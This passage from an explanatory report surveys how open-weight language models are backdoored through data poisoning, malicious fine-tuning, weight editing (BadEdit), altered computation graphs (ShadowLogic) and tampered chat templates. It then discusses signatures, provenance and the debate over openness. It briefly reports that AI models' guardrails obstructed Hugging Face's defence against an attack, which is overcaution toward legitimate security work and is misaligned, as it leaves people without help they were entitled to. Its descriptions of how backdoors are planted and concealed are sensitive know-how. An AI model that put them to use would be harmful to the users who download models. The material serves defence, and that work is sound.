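| Malicious fine-tuning | The weights, some examples and computing power | Side effects from the examples |
| Weight edit | The weights and a way to calculate the change | Stands out against a trusted original |
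| Altered computation graph | A file format that stores the model's operations | Extra operations that an inspector can find |
| Altered chat template | Control of the file or page that users download | Instructions that anyone can read |

Data poisoning is the only one of these routes that requires no control over the model or its files. The attacker plants documents where a developer is likely to collect them, and if the attack works, the developer's official release contains the backdoor. ProjectDiscovery cites a finding by Anthropic that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays roughly constant as models grow. The attacker still can't control how the developer filters the data or trains the model afterwards.

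Some file formats store a model's computation graph, which is the list of operations that a program carries out with the weights. In 2024, HiddenLayer showed with a technique called ShadowLogic that an attacker can add operations to this graph that check for a trigger and replace the output, without changing any weights. Later fine-tuning usually changes the weights but not the graph, so this kind of backdoor may survive it. The attack doesn't work on files that store only weights, because the user's own software supplies the operations.

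Security researchers had warned about chat templates before criminals used them. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* describes how an attacker can hide instructions in a GGUF file's template, and can make a repository display a clean template online while users download a different one. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* later examined public templates on a large scale, because most people know little about what their models receive when they run. Switching to the Safetensors format would not remove the risk. According to 黃, it doesn't allow anyone to attach a program to the end of a file, but models saved in it still depend on a separate template.

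Weight editing saves an attacker little money compared with these routes. BadEdit needed 15 examples and a few minutes, while Paxton-Fear's fine-tuning needed ten examples and an hour. Almost anyone could afford either. A false template requires no training, which may be one reason criminals have preferred it.

Precision is the stronger argument for editing, because fine-tuning can also teach the model the topics and style of its training examples. However, ProjectDiscovery's fine-tuned models performed almost perfectly on the kinds of ordinary requests it tested, so an attacker with a narrow aim may gain little from the extra precision.

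Anyone can take as long as they like to edit or fine-tune an open-weight model. An insider or intruder with only a short time to change a closed model would have more reason to prefer editing to fine-tuning, since a quick calculation could replace a training run. Weight changes may also become more attractive to other attackers as hosting sites get better at finding malicious scripts and templates, because a backdoor among billions of weights is harder to find than one in a readable template.

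### Signatures and provenance

A digital signature lets a user check whether a file is the one its publisher released. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. An impostor who swaps the file could also replace an unsigned hash, but can't sign a new one without the secret key.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls for integrity protection throughout a model's life. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for organisations that run open-weight models themselves. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* gives the central advice as "establish provenance before behavior". An organisation should first use signatures to confirm that it has the published file, and only then test how the model behaves. If a model has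 no signature, the organisation should record its integrity as an open risk. Microsoft and NVIDIA explain that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves".

A valid signature shows who signed a model but doesn't show that the model is safe. If ProjectDiscovery had signed its backdoored model, every download would have passed the check. The November attackers uploaded models under their own account names and could have signed those too. A signature would have been more useful against the fake Privacy Filter, because the attackers could not have signed it as OpenAI. But signing protects only users who know which key to expect and refuse files without the right signature.

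The signature must also cover everything else that affects the model's output. The November attack changed the template but not the weights. A user who had recorded the file's original hash and refused updates would not have received the new template. Newer designs have more parts to protect. Help Net Security reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next both have the kind of memory that the BadEngram attack alters, and that in one experiment the attack changed about 0.02 per cent of the model's parameters.

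Signatures become less useful further down the distribution chain. Quantising a model changes its weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches. The person who made the quantised copy can sign it, but this only identifies that person. If the conversion gives the same result every time, a user can repeat it from the signed original and compare the files. Merged and fine-tuned models are harder to check this way, because the user would need all the source models, training data and settings, and training rarely produces the same weights twice.

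A fuller provenance record would list each step, who performed it and which signed files it used. But even a complete record depends on the honesty of whoever trained the first model. The security company F5 Labs notes that users of open-weight models have no guarantee that the training process was sound.

For these reasons, Microsoft and NVIDIA don't consider the check before installation sufficient. They advise organisations to watch for changes to the repositories they rely on, and to keep filters, access restrictions and human oversight that they can update faster than a developer can retrain a model.

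### Whether openness helps or harms

Open weights make most of this distribution chain possible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, argues that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks. Responsibility is also harder to assign. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters that everyone involved shares it once a model is public, but that the original developer still has a duty to anticipate foreseeable harms and provide tools to reduce them.

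Supporters of openness point to what outsiders can do with the weights. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, credits open models with increasing transparency, letting many people test for weaknesses and making the market less concentrated. In July 2026, 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, signed a letter urging the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", as ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports. Many of the signatories build, host or sell hardware for such models, but Hugging Face had also recently relied on one. When it came under attack that month, the guardrails of American AI models got in the way of its defence, so it turned to a Chinese open model.

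People disagree about how much outsiders can learn by inspecting weights. Semgrep, Paxton-Fear's employer, argued that weights can't be inspected, so the supply chain can't be audited. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that this mistakes an integrity problem for a secrecy problem. It argues that users need evidence of a model's origin, reproducible training and files that reveal tampering more than they need to understand every weight. Both sides agree on the need for provenance and independent verification.

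The Qwen case supports a modest version of the argument for openness. Cohere could run the model in a sealed environment and record every action, and other researchers could question its interpretation and try to reproduce the result on their own copies. Customers of a closed service can't run these tests on their own copies or check whether the weights have changed since yesterday. They avoid the risk that one of the strangers who handled a downloaded copy altered it, but they have to trust one company's internal controls.

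Governments have so far tended to restrict models by country of origin. The Indian Express reports that in October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Cohere asked governments to clarify whether such restrictions also cover Chinese models that run entirely on government computers. A rule based on the developer's country would not stop someone from corrupting an American or European model and uploading it under a convincing name.
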